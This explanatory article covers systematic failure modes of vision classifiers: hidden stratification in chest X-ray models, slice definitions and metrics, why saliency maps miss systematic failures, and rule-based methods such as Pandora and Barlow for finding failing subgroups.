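# Finding the systematic failure modes of vision models

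## What is a systematic failure mode?

A systematic failure mode is a kind of image that a person can describe and on which an image classifier does markedly worse than on other images. An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one of a fixed set of answers, such as "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung". Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from thousands of example images, each with a label, the answer attached to it by a person or an automatic tool. Developers then measure the network on a test set of labelled images that were not used in training. They usually report an average score, which can be high even when the classifier has a systematic failure mode.

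A much-studied case involves pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined a standard type of network on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and found that it had repeatedly missed pneumothoraces without a drain. The radiologist then labelled the test set for drains so that the team could score cases with and without them separately.

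They measured performance by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on pneumothoraces with drains and 0.77 on those without. About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. The network did worse on untreated pneumothoraces, which can be fatal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification when a class contains unlabelled subgroups on which performance may differ.

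The gap alone doesn't prove that the network relied on the drain, because small untreated pneumothoraces are hard to see, and radiologists miss them too. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) partly separates the two explanations. It tested eight large pretrained models on only the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces, so that size could no longer explain much. When a chest drain was visible, one model, MedImageInsights, detected 96.7% of these cases. Without a drain, none of the eight did better than guessing until the researchers retrained the models' internal weights for the task, and even then MedImageInsights reached only 72%.

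Some models avoid the problem. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial system whose training labels covered 124 findings, including drains. Its AUC for ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981, and it did no worse on images without drains. However, the test images came from the same population as the training images, and the corresponding author had an address at the company that sells the system. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) found a small gap for another medical model on the CXR-14 images, 0.840 with drains against 0.812 without. The drain labels were unreliable, because an automatic tool had labelled the images without a pneumothorax, and three of the five that the team inspected showed a drain the tool had missed.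 The size of the failure evidently depends on the model, its training labels and how researchers measure it.

### Slices, margins and coherence

Accuracy, the share of images a classifier gets right, can hide a gap just as AUC can. In this invented example, a classifier has to tell whether a street photograph contains a bicycle.

| Photographs | Number | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Share of all errors |
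|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 900 | 890 | 10 | 98.9% | 20% |
| Night | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% | 100% |

A developer who looks only at the bottom row sees 95% accuracy and misses that the classifier is wrong four times in ten after dark.

The night photographs form a slice, a group of images that share an attribute. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, state formally when a model underperforms on a slice. Let S = 1 for images inside the slice and S = 0 for images outside it, let ℓ be a measure of performance such as accuracy, and let ε be a margin that the user chooses. The condition is

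E[ℓ | S = 1] < E[ℓ | S = 0] − ε

In words, expected performance inside the slice is lower than expected performance outside it by more than the margin ε. Eyuboglu and colleagues set ε at ten percentage points in their experiments, and the night slice meets that standard, since 60 is less than 98.9 minus 10. The definition doesn't fix the margin, and a wider one yields fewer failure modes in the same model. Seah and colleagues treated a difference of 0.05 in AUC as the smallest that matters clinically.

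*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) gives a more recent definition, which compares error rates with and without the attribute among images of the same class. This comparison is fairer because it controls for how hard each class is to classify. For example, if night photographs contained more bicycles than daylight ones, and bicycles were harder to classify than empty streets, the night slice could count as a systematic failure under the earlier definition even if darkness did not make images harder to classify.

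A condition on performance alone is too easy to satisfy. A group made up of all 50 misclassified photographs has zero accuracy, but it shows a developer only that errors exist. A useful slice also needs coherence, the degree to which its images share one attribute that a person can name. "Taken at night" is coherent, and so is "collapsed lung without a drain", at least to a physician. A failure mode is therefore a slice that a person can describe and on which the model falls short by more than the chosen margin.

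The seriousness of a systematic failure mode depends partly on its error rate and its error coverage. The error rate is the share of the slice's images that the model misclassifies, which is 40% for the night photographs. Error coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the slice, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Either figure can mislead without the other. Five photographs taken at night in heavy snow might have an error rate of 100%, but fixing them would remove only a tenth of the model's errors. The slice "all photographs" covers every error, at an error rate of 5%, but doesn't help explain any of them. Neither figure measures harm, so a small slice of untreated patients can matter more than a large slice of treated ones.

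### Systematic failures and scattered mistakes

Every classifier also makes mistakes that have no common cause, so some groups in a test set will have lower accuracy than others by chance, however the set is divided. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues controlled for this on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of 60,000 images in 20 broad classes, each split into five finer ones. They trained a network on the broad classes only, then measured its accuracy on each finer class. The worst finer class could fall more than 30 percentage points below its broad class. They then shuffled the finer labels within each broad class to create random groups for comparison. The variance in accuracy between groups dropped by 66% on average, so chance accounted for roughly a third of the original variance and the rest was related to the content of the images.

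A systematic failure affects the same patients or the same places each time, while scattered mistakes affect all users at about the average rate. Developers can also look for the cause of a systematic failure and describe the failure in a warning.

### Three common causes

Rarity is the simplest cause. Training reduces the total error over all examples, and a small subgroup contributes little to that total. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues removed 75% of the dolphin images from the CIFAR-100 training data, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell by only four points. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, though. A hip-fracture network with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of fractures overall but 91.1% of cervical fractures, which made up 13% of the cases. It did better on subtrochanteric fractures, detecting 95.7%, even though they were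 rarer.

A spurious correlation is a link in the data between a class and a cue that doesn't help define it, such as a chest drain in images of pneumothorax (collapsed lung). A model that relies on drains tends to miss a pneumothorax when there is no drain and to raise a false alarm when a drain is present but the lung isn't collapsed. Eyuboglu and colleagues list other examples in a survey of known failures, including the violet ink that dermatologists use to mark suspicious skin lesions. Melanoma detectors that rely on the ink do worse on lesions without it. Researchers still use drains to test remedies for spurious correlations. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes training data designed so that 75% of the pneumothorax cases contain a drain.

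The remaining cause in Eyuboglu and colleagues' scheme is mislabelled subgroups. MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays, labels each case "normal" or "abnormal". A radiologist rechecked the images and found that 92% of fractures had been labelled "abnormal", but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on these labels, and its AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 on degenerative disease. Bad labels may explain only part of this gap, because degenerative changes are also faint, and the team counts faint visual features as a separate, fourth cause. On metal implants, which are rare in MURA but bright and sharply outlined, the network's AUC was 0.98. To isolate the effect of labels, the same team gave a quarter of CIFAR-100's mountain images a random label, and accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%.

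### Groups chosen in advance, and groups nobody thought of

Once someone has named a group, measuring a model's error rate on it is straightforward. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) chose their groups in advance. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each face by skin type and gender, and ran three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs' overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. Their error rates were 20.8% to 34.7% on darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% on lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces but at least 61% of each program's errors.

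Error rates depended on the combination of skin type and gender. The program from Face++ misclassified 0.7% of darker-skinned men, 6.0% of lighter-skinned women and 34.5% of darker-skinned women. Reporting separate figures for skin type and gender would have made this pattern harder to see. A follow-up paper, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), found that Amazon's product had an error rate of 31.37% on darker-skinned women and 8.66% overall, while a product from the company Kairos had rates of 22.50% and 6.60%. All these figures describe products of the late 2010s.

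Buolamwini and Gebru had good reason to suspect skin type and gender, but nobody had recorded chest drains in CXR-14, and that failure was found only because a radiologist happened to notice the pattern. Splitting test data by recorded attributes is still the standard approach in medicine, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), but it cannot detect differences in the image signal that clinical records omit. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also warns that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the information developers have.

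It is harder to find the groups that nobody thought to check. A person can look through the errors by eye, perhaps with saliency maps (heatmaps of the pixels that influenced a single prediction, according to an attribution method), but will find a failure mode only if they recognise the pattern. A slice discovery method automates the search. It takes a trained model and labelled images and returns candidate failure modes, which a person still has to review.

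### Embeddings and vision-language models

An algorithm of this kind needs a way to tell that two images are alike when no label records the likeness. Many use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network assigns to images so that similar images get similar lists. The network works in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into new numbers, and the embedding usually comes from a layer just before the final answer. In the eight models that Li and colleagues compared, the embedding of a whole image had between 512 and 1,536 numbers. The algorithm can treat each list as the coordinates of a point and look for neighbourhoods where errors are dense. Which images end up close together depends on the network's training. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* points out that training pushes a network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to its task, so a subtle difference in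 how scanners record an image may leave little trace in the embedding even when it causes errors.

A vision-language model is trained on images and text together. In CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training), one network embeds images and another embeds text in the same space. Training on captioned images moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. One can then rank images by how close their embeddings are to that of the phrase "chest X-ray with a drain", without labelling any images for drains. Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, Domino, uses such a shared space to attach descriptions to slices. Other vision-language models can generate a sentence describing an image.

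The text used to train vision-language models limits what they learn. Li and colleagues note that vague or incomplete radiology reports can lead a model to discard fine visual differences that the reports do not mention. Vision-language models can also learn the same spurious correlations as ordinary classifiers. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier test in which all six CLIP-based models did better on chest X-rays with drains than on those without. A discovery method built on such a model may therefore share a weakness with the classifier it examines.

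## Why do explanations of single predictions miss systematic failures?

A developer who wants to know why a classifier got an image wrong will often start with a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that mattered for that output. A systematic failure is a pattern across many images, so a map of one image rarely reveals it.

### Computing a heatmap

Before it gives an answer, a classifier computes a score for each class. Let F be the score for one class and xᵢ the brightness of pixel i. The gradient saliency map gives that pixel the value

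Mᵢ = |∂F/∂xᵢ|

Each pixel's value in the heatmap is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets brighter or darker. Suppose that brightening one pixel by 0.01 would raise the score for "collapsed lung" by 0.05, while the same change to another pixel would raise it by only 0.001. Their values are 5 and 0.1, so the first pixel stands out and the second hardly shows.

Gradient maps tend to look speckled, and researchers have devised several variants. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the score among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, in proportion to their contributions, until it reaches the pixels, whose shares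 add up to the score.

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) produces a coarser map. It uses a late layer of the network, whose output is a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid has high values where the network has detected a particular pattern. Let Aₖ be the k-th grid. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all the cells of that grid to get a weight αₖ, then computes

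heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

and stretches the result to the size of the image. If two grids have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a cell where their values are 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell where their values are 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which the method replaces with zero. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* describes Grad-CAM as a widely used tool for auditing models in medical imaging.

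### What one heatmap leaves out

The invented bicycle classifier from earlier fails on night photographs. A heatmap of one of these failures might highlight a street lamp. The heatmap doesn't show how many other photographs contain a lamp, or whether the classifier gets those wrong more often than the rest. Calculating an error rate or error coverage takes many images and their correct labels, but the heatmap uses one image and no label. Darkness also fills the whole photograph, so a heatmap can't mark it by highlighting one patch of pixels. The same is true of a colour cast or the noise of a particular scanner.

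The cue may even be missing from the images on which the model fails. The chest X-ray network described earlier missed collapsed lungs when there was no drain, and a heatmap of one of those X-rays cannot highlight a drain that isn't there. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a planted cue. A model learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch in the training images, and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A Grad-CAM heatmap of one of these mistakes gave no sign of the patch, but the researchers revealed it by tracing the prediction back to the training images that had influenced it most.

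However, heatmaps of single predictions can hint at a cue that always appears in the same place. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a model trained on images with a marker in one corner. Its accuracy was 98.0% on test images with the marker and 63.0% on images without it. The peak of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell in that corner in every marked image and in 92% of unmarked ones. For the gradient map, the figures were 96% and 56%. Someone who repeatedly saw the peak over an empty corner would have reason to investigate, but the heatmap of an unmarked image would not show what the cue was.

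A model can rely on a misleading cue even if a few of its heatmaps look sensible. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* that some explanations will look valid simply because those images lack the cue. A reviewer who doesn't know what the cue is or how common it is would have to check many heatmaps before ruling it out. *RoentMod* (2025) raises the same problem in medical imaging, where the reviewers have to be experts.

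### A test with planted cues

It is hard to use an ordinary model to test whether heatmaps reveal an unknown cue, because nobody knows all the cues the model uses. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore planted the cues themselves. Their three tasks were assigning X-rays of children's hands to one of five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. In each task, they altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag (the letters "MGH"), adding a pattern of vertical stripes, or blurring the background. In the hand X-rays, they added the tag to the pre-puberty class.

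They then checked that the models had learned to use the cues. They took cue-free images that a model had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how often the model switched to the class paired with the cue. They treated a model as defective if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

The team compared heatmaps with a standard measure of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They calculated three main scores:

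- The known-signal score compares the defective model's heatmap of an image containing the cue with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the cue. A high score means that the method finds a cue that is in the picture.
- The cause-for-concern score compares the defective and normal models' heatmaps of images without the cue. A high score is bad, because the defective model's heatmaps look like those of a sound model.
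- The false-alarm score compares the two models' heatmaps of images with the cue. A high score is again bad, because the normal model appears to rely on a cue that it doesn't use.

These are the results for the hospital tag in the bone-age task:

| Score | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (high is good) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
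| Cause for concern (low is good) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm (low is good) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but they also tended to highlight it for the normal model. When Adebayo and colleagues compared the normal model's heatmaps with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag, the scores were 0.46 to 0.61, not far below the defective model's. Guided backpropagation was the best at finding a known tag and the worst on the other two scores.

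The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. The team concludes that heatmaps do not alert a user to an unknown cue, and the score of 0.75 for guided backpropagation supports that. But the other three scores, 0.35 to 0.39, count as weak similarity on the team's scale, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. That difference may be little help in practice, because a developer usually has only one model and no sound model to compare it with. Two sound models trained separately might also produce different heatmaps.

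The methods failed to detect blur even when it was in the image. The known-signal scores fell to between 0.13 and 0.21 in the bone-age task, and none exceeded 0.35 in the other tasks. The blur covered only the background, so a heatmap could have marked it.

### Asking about a concept instead of pixels

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user names. The user collects images that contain the concept, such as a hospital tag, and images that don't. The network processes both sets, and a simple linear classifier learns to separate them by their activations, the numbers that one of the network's layers produces. The direction perpendicular to the dividing boundary is the concept vector v. For an image with activations h, the sensitivity to the concept is

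S = ∇ₕF · v

This is the rate at which the class score changes as the activations move in the concept's direction. The usual TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which S is positive. It therefore summarises many images, unlike a heatmap. (Concept bottleneck models go further and make every prediction from named concepts.)

For the bone-age models, the team used six concepts that a radiologist would check, including the finger joints and the wrist, with 325 images for each. They also tested the planted cues as concepts. TCAV exposed the models' reliance on the tag and the stripes but struggled with blur. It was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. When the team tested only the six medical concepts, a statistical test could not distinguish the defective models' scores from the normal model's. Someone therefore has to suspect a cue before TCAV can confirm that a model relies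 on it.

The team found the same problem with a third kind of explanation, which ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. Tagged training images ranked higher when the test image had a tag, so the user needed to know to choose a tagged test image.

### Two hundred people judge the models

Similarity scores may not reflect what a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants judged dog-breed classifiers using SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or the predictions alone. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of two groups about the possible misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings.

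| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Defective model, not told | Defective model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No method led the uninformed participants to reject the defective models conclusively. All three lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and participants who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3. Among participants who knew about the cues, only the TCAV group rejected the defective models, with a median rating of 2, while those who saw heatmaps gave a median of 3.

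About a quarter of the participants were unfamiliar with machine learning, and specialists might do better. But a warning that misleading cues might be present should have made the task much easier, and it did not change the median for heatmap users.

### Confirming a suspected cue

Adebayo and colleagues still recommend heatmaps when a developer suspects a visible cue. They advise choosing images that contain the cue and computing the heatmap for the class associated with it. In *Mask of Truth*, the attribution method SHAP helped reveal such a cue in real chest X-rays by highlighting pacemakers when a model predicted an enlarged heart. A pacemaker doesn't enlarge the heart, but the two often occur together, so a physician can easily interpret the finding. Other heatmaps highlighted the edges of the image for no apparent reason, and the researchers caution that SHAP may miss shortcuts such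 as scanner noise.

Even a clear highlight on a suspected cue may be misleading. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the answer. In the third, no training images had watermarks. The networks trained on the uneven data clearly used the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 on similar test images to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

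The heatmaps barely reflected this difference. Under all three conditions, pixels in the watermarked area had about twice the importance of an average pixel when the watermark was present, and about average importance when it wasn't. Across five attribution methods, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance. Whether the network was trained on uneven or balanced watermarks explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark's importance was highest for networks trained without any watermarks.

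Clark and colleagues conclude that heatmaps mostly highlight whatever is conspicuous in the image. When they reversed the numerical coding of brightness, so that dark pixels had high values but the picture stayed the same, two of the heatmap methods began to give the watermark less importance than the same area without it. *RoentMod* cites a related finding that some heatmaps stay nearly identical after researchers replace a network's learned weights with random ones.

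Clark and colleagues also tested a cue that has no location in the image. They darkened half of the animal photographs in a training set and lightened half of the vehicle photographs, then measured how much importance the heatmaps gave to lightness as opposed to hue and saturation. The networks' AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the correct answer, so they depended on it heavily. For four of the five methods, the importance of lightness rose and fell with the brightness of the test image, whether or not a network had learned to use lightness.

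The evidence is mixed. In the textbook experiment with the corner marker, a model that had never trained on the marker rarely produced a heatmap that peaked in that corner. The two experiments used different measures, and a watermark can receive above-average importance without containing the highest peak. A developer can find out whether a particular model relies on a suspected cue by removing it from the image, or adding it to an image of another class, and seeing whether the prediction changes.

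### Do explanations help people find faults?

Some user studies are more favourable to heatmaps than the one by Adebayo and colleagues. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) reports experiments with 1,150 people, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) discusses them again. In one experiment, 242 participants studied a classifier of huskies and wolves that relies on snow in the background. They saw images with explanations in three sessions of five images each, and after each session tried to predict the classifier's answers on new images without help. SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and occlusion (a method that covers parts of the image and records how the score changes) all improved their predictions. No attribution method helped in another experiment, which used failure cases from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

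The husky result is compatible with the earlier findings because snow is easy to see and has a definite place in the picture. The participants also saw fifteen explained images, so they had a chance to notice what recurred. In the experiments, the usual automatic scores for how faithfully a heatmap reflects a model did not predict whether the heatmap would help a person.

Comparing many images may reveal much of what a model relies on, even without an explanation. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people to identify which attributes a biased model was using. People who compared only images and the model's predictions did better than those who received concept-based explanations. Another group saw counterfactual explanations, which are edited versions of an image that change the model's answer. This group did about as well as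 the one with only images and predictions, and identified some attributes more accurately.

The 2026 studies disagree. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) gave eight experts a tool for debugging the vision-language model CLIP. The tool showed which internal components contributed to a prediction and let the user strengthen or weaken them. Seven of the eight recognised that written text in an image was misleading the model, and all eight recognised a gender bias in a second task. All eight corrected both predictions, though one fixed the text problem by trial and error without having identified it. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small, and being able to adjust the components may have helped as much as seeing which ones contributed.

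*When more precision is worse* (2026) found that people can see a fault in an explanation without treating it as a fault. Participants rated AI systems based on the concepts the systems used to represent a scene. They did not rate a system lower for using irrelevant background features alongside the relevant ones, and they rated it higher when it used background features instead of the relevant ones.

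A systematic review of studies on saliency maps, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), offers a partial explanation for the mixed record. The maps helped more often when people had to judge the AI than when they had to judge the image. The AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while the design of the explanation had surprisingly little effect. Saliency maps may well help people understand a model without reliably leading them to a fault that nobody has suggested to them.

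### Clustering many heatmaps

Attribution can reveal more when an algorithm compares the heatmaps of a whole dataset. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis to do this. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's reactions.

The method first computes a heatmap for each image by layer-wise relevance propagation and shrinks all the heatmaps to the same small size. It then builds a network of similarities in which similar heatmaps have strong links. One common formula for the link between heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ is

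sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the link weakens with distance. Spectral clustering uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links to find groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. A large gap between successive eigenvalues of the matrix indicates that the groups are well separated. A person then inspects the groups and decides what each has in common.

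Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the method to PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a source tag, a line of text in the corner that credits the photographer. One classifier, an older type of model than today's neural networks, had learned to use the tag to recognize horses. The method sorted this classifier's heatmaps for "horse" into four groups: a horse and rider, a tag in upright pictures, a tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. The tag presumably formed two groups because the method groups heatmaps by where they are bright, and the tag's position depends on the shape of the picture.

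The discovery about aeroplanes was more impressive, because the researchers had already spotted the tag in individual heatmaps. The neural network required square images, so the team had filled in the borders of photographs that weren't square. The network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by this filler, which continued the plain blue of the sky. The team missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, but clustering revealed it. Changing the filler strongly affected the network's output.

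Clark and colleagues use the horse case as a prime example of a finding to recheck, because a conspicuous tag might be highlighted in a heatmap whether or not the model uses it. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed that the classifier does rely on the tag by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting one onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". On the same horse pictures, a neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, so the tag's visibility alone cannot explain the difference between the two models' heatmaps. The criticism is stronger for clusters that nobody has checked by editing the images.

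A cluster of similar heatmaps also does not by itself establish a failure mode, because the analysis groups images by the apparent basis of the prediction, regardless of whether the prediction was right. The tag classifier did well on tagged horses in the benchmark but would fail on horses without a tag. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that a person still has to decide whether an unusual cluster reflects a valid strategy or a spurious one. Delzer and Bender found that the method works poorly when the cues are complex or when very few images break the usual link between cue and class, and those few images are often the ones the model gets wrong.

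Later work connects heatmaps to errors more directly. Achara, Puyol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, divide each image into regions, rank the regions by importance and combine the rankings across the dataset. They compare the combined ranking with those from two other models, one trained to predict a sensitive attribute, such as a patient's demographic group, and one trained on balanced data. If the regions that matter to the model under test also matter to the attribute predictor but not to the balanced model, the model under test may be using the attribute as a shortcut.

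A single summary of the dataset can miss a cue that occurs in only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the comparison separately for each image and clusters the results. On five datasets, the clusters differed in their error rates, and the riskiest ones helped identify subsets containing a large share of the model's errors. Unlike most slice discovery methods, this one requires the user to know the relevant attribute beforehand.

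### The two approaches compared

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, distinguish the two kinds of method by scope. Attribution methods explain individual predictions, while slice discovery methods look for weaknesses across a dataset. But Achara, Manickam and colleagues observe that a discovered slice may show where a model is vulnerable without showing whether one visual cue, several cues or a lack of relevant evidence caused its errors.

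| | Explanation of a single prediction | Slice discovery method |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A trained model and one image | A trained model and many labelled images |
| Output | A heatmap of that image | Groups of images that are candidate failure modes |
| Question answered | Which pixels mattered for this output? | On what kinds of image does the model do worse? |
| Typical error | Highlights a conspicuous feature that the model doesn't use, or misses a cue that has no location or is absent from the image | Returns a group with no attribute that a person can name, or one whose shared attribute isn't the cause of the errors |

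## How are failures found as rules over named attributes?

A slice discovery method can return a group of images that nobody knows how to describe. One way to prevent this is to describe every image in a fixed set of terms before looking for errors. A street photograph might get the description "night: yes, rain: no, crowd: yes". The method then searches the descriptions for combinations on which the model is wrong unusually often, such as "night and rain". Each combination it finds is a rule, and if the descriptions are right, every image that satisfies the rule has the attributes it names.

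Researchers first paid people to write the descriptions, then took them from the internal features of a neural network, and now mostly get them from vision-language models.

### Attributes from crowd workers

Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), in *Towards Accountable AI*, introduced Pandora, an early system of this kind. They tried it on a program that writes captions for photographs, but the same analysis works for a classifier. In the captioning program, a detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model turns the words into 500 candidate captions, and a third component picks the best one. Crowd workers judged whether each caption for 1,000 images was good enough for a visually impaired person, and accepted 57.8%. The workers also corrected the detector's word lists, and the corrected objects and activities became the attributes.

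Pandora sorts the images into topics and fits a decision tree to each topic. A decision tree repeatedly splits the images by their attributes, such as whether anyone is standing. Each final group is a leaf, and the splits that lead to it make up its rule. In kitchen scenes, captions often failed when someone was standing. Nushi and colleagues looked at those images and found that people preferred captions with a more specific activity, such as cooking.

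They also built trees from the detector's uncorrected words. These trees showed that captions for baseball scenes were usually wrong when the detector reported a kite. The detector also reported a cat in 20% of all images, although only 3.8% contained one. An incorrect attribute can therefore help predict a failure, but a rule such as "baseball and kite" then describes the detector's confusion more than the content of the photographs.

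With the workers' attributes, the separate trees for each topic were 75.6% accurate at predicting whether people would accept a caption. A single tree for all topics was 59.7% accurate, barely better than always predicting "yes", so the conditions for failure evidently differed between topics. But the 1,000 images were spread over 30 topics, so each tree had only about 33.

### Barlow: attributes from a robust network

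Crowd labelling is slow and expensive, and people may not label the features a network relies on. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), three of whom had helped design Pandora, therefore replaced the crowd workers with a second neural network in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*. They called their method Barlow, after the perceptual psychologist Horace Barlow.

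The second network is trained adversarially, which means that it learns to give the right answer even after someone has altered the image slightly in the most harmful way possible. If x is an image, y its label, h the network with internal weights θ, and ℓ a measure of how wrong an answer is, training solves

min over θ of E[ max ℓ(h(x′), y) ], where ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ρ

The inner maximum picks the worst altered copy x′ within a distance ρ of the original, with ρ set to 3. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to do as well as possible on those copies. Earlier research had found that the features in a network trained this way correspond to recognisable things more often than those in an ordinary network.

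Barlow then works as follows:

1. It runs every image through the robust network and records the values in the layer just before the class scores. Each of these roughly two thousand values is a candidate attribute.
2. It groups the images by class. Grouping by the true label ("all images of purses") helps to explain misses, and grouping by the model's answer ("all images it called a purse") helps to explain false alarms.
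3. Within a group, it ranks the features by mutual information with failure and keeps the top 20. If E is 1 for a misclassified image and 0 otherwise, the mutual information of a feature F is I(F; E) = H(E) − H(E | F), where H measures uncertainty in bits. A high value means that knowing the feature makes failure easier to predict.
4. It fits a decision tree with at most three levels of questions. A leaf counts as a failure mode if its error rate exceeds the group's base error rate by a margin δ and its error coverage exceeds a threshold τ. The team used 0.1 and 0.2 in its evaluation.
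5. A person works out what the feature represents from the six images that activate it most, heatmaps of where it is active, and copies of the images altered to strengthen it.

The classifier being examined can be an ordinary one. In that case, it may not use the features used to explain its failures, so Singla and colleagues treat those features as attributes of the images.

### The purse without a buckle

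In one example, the classifier was a standard network trained on ImageNet, and the group was all images labelled "purse". The most informative feature responded to buckles. The tree had a single split, based on whether that feature's value was below 0.3641. The counts in this table are calculated from the published rates and the 1,300 images in the class.

| Purse images | Number | Misclassified | Error rate | Error coverage |
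|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckle feature weak (below 0.3641) | 615 | 257 | 0.4179 | 0.6409 |
| Buckle feature strong | 685 | 144 | 0.2102 | 0.3591 |
| All | 1,300 | 401 | 0.3085 | 1 |

Just under half the purses had a weak buckle feature, and they accounted for 64% of the errors. To score a whole tree, the team uses the average leaf error rate (ALER), which weights each leaf's error rate by its error coverage:

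ALER = Σ (error rate × error coverage) = 0.4179 × 0.6409 + 0.2102 × 0.3591 = 0.3433

The ALER is the average error rate of the leaf that contains a randomly chosen error. Its weights add up to 1, so at least one leaf has an error rate at least as high as the ALER. A tree that didn't separate errors from correct predictions at all would have an ALER equal to the base rate of 0.3085, so the buckle question adds about 0.035.

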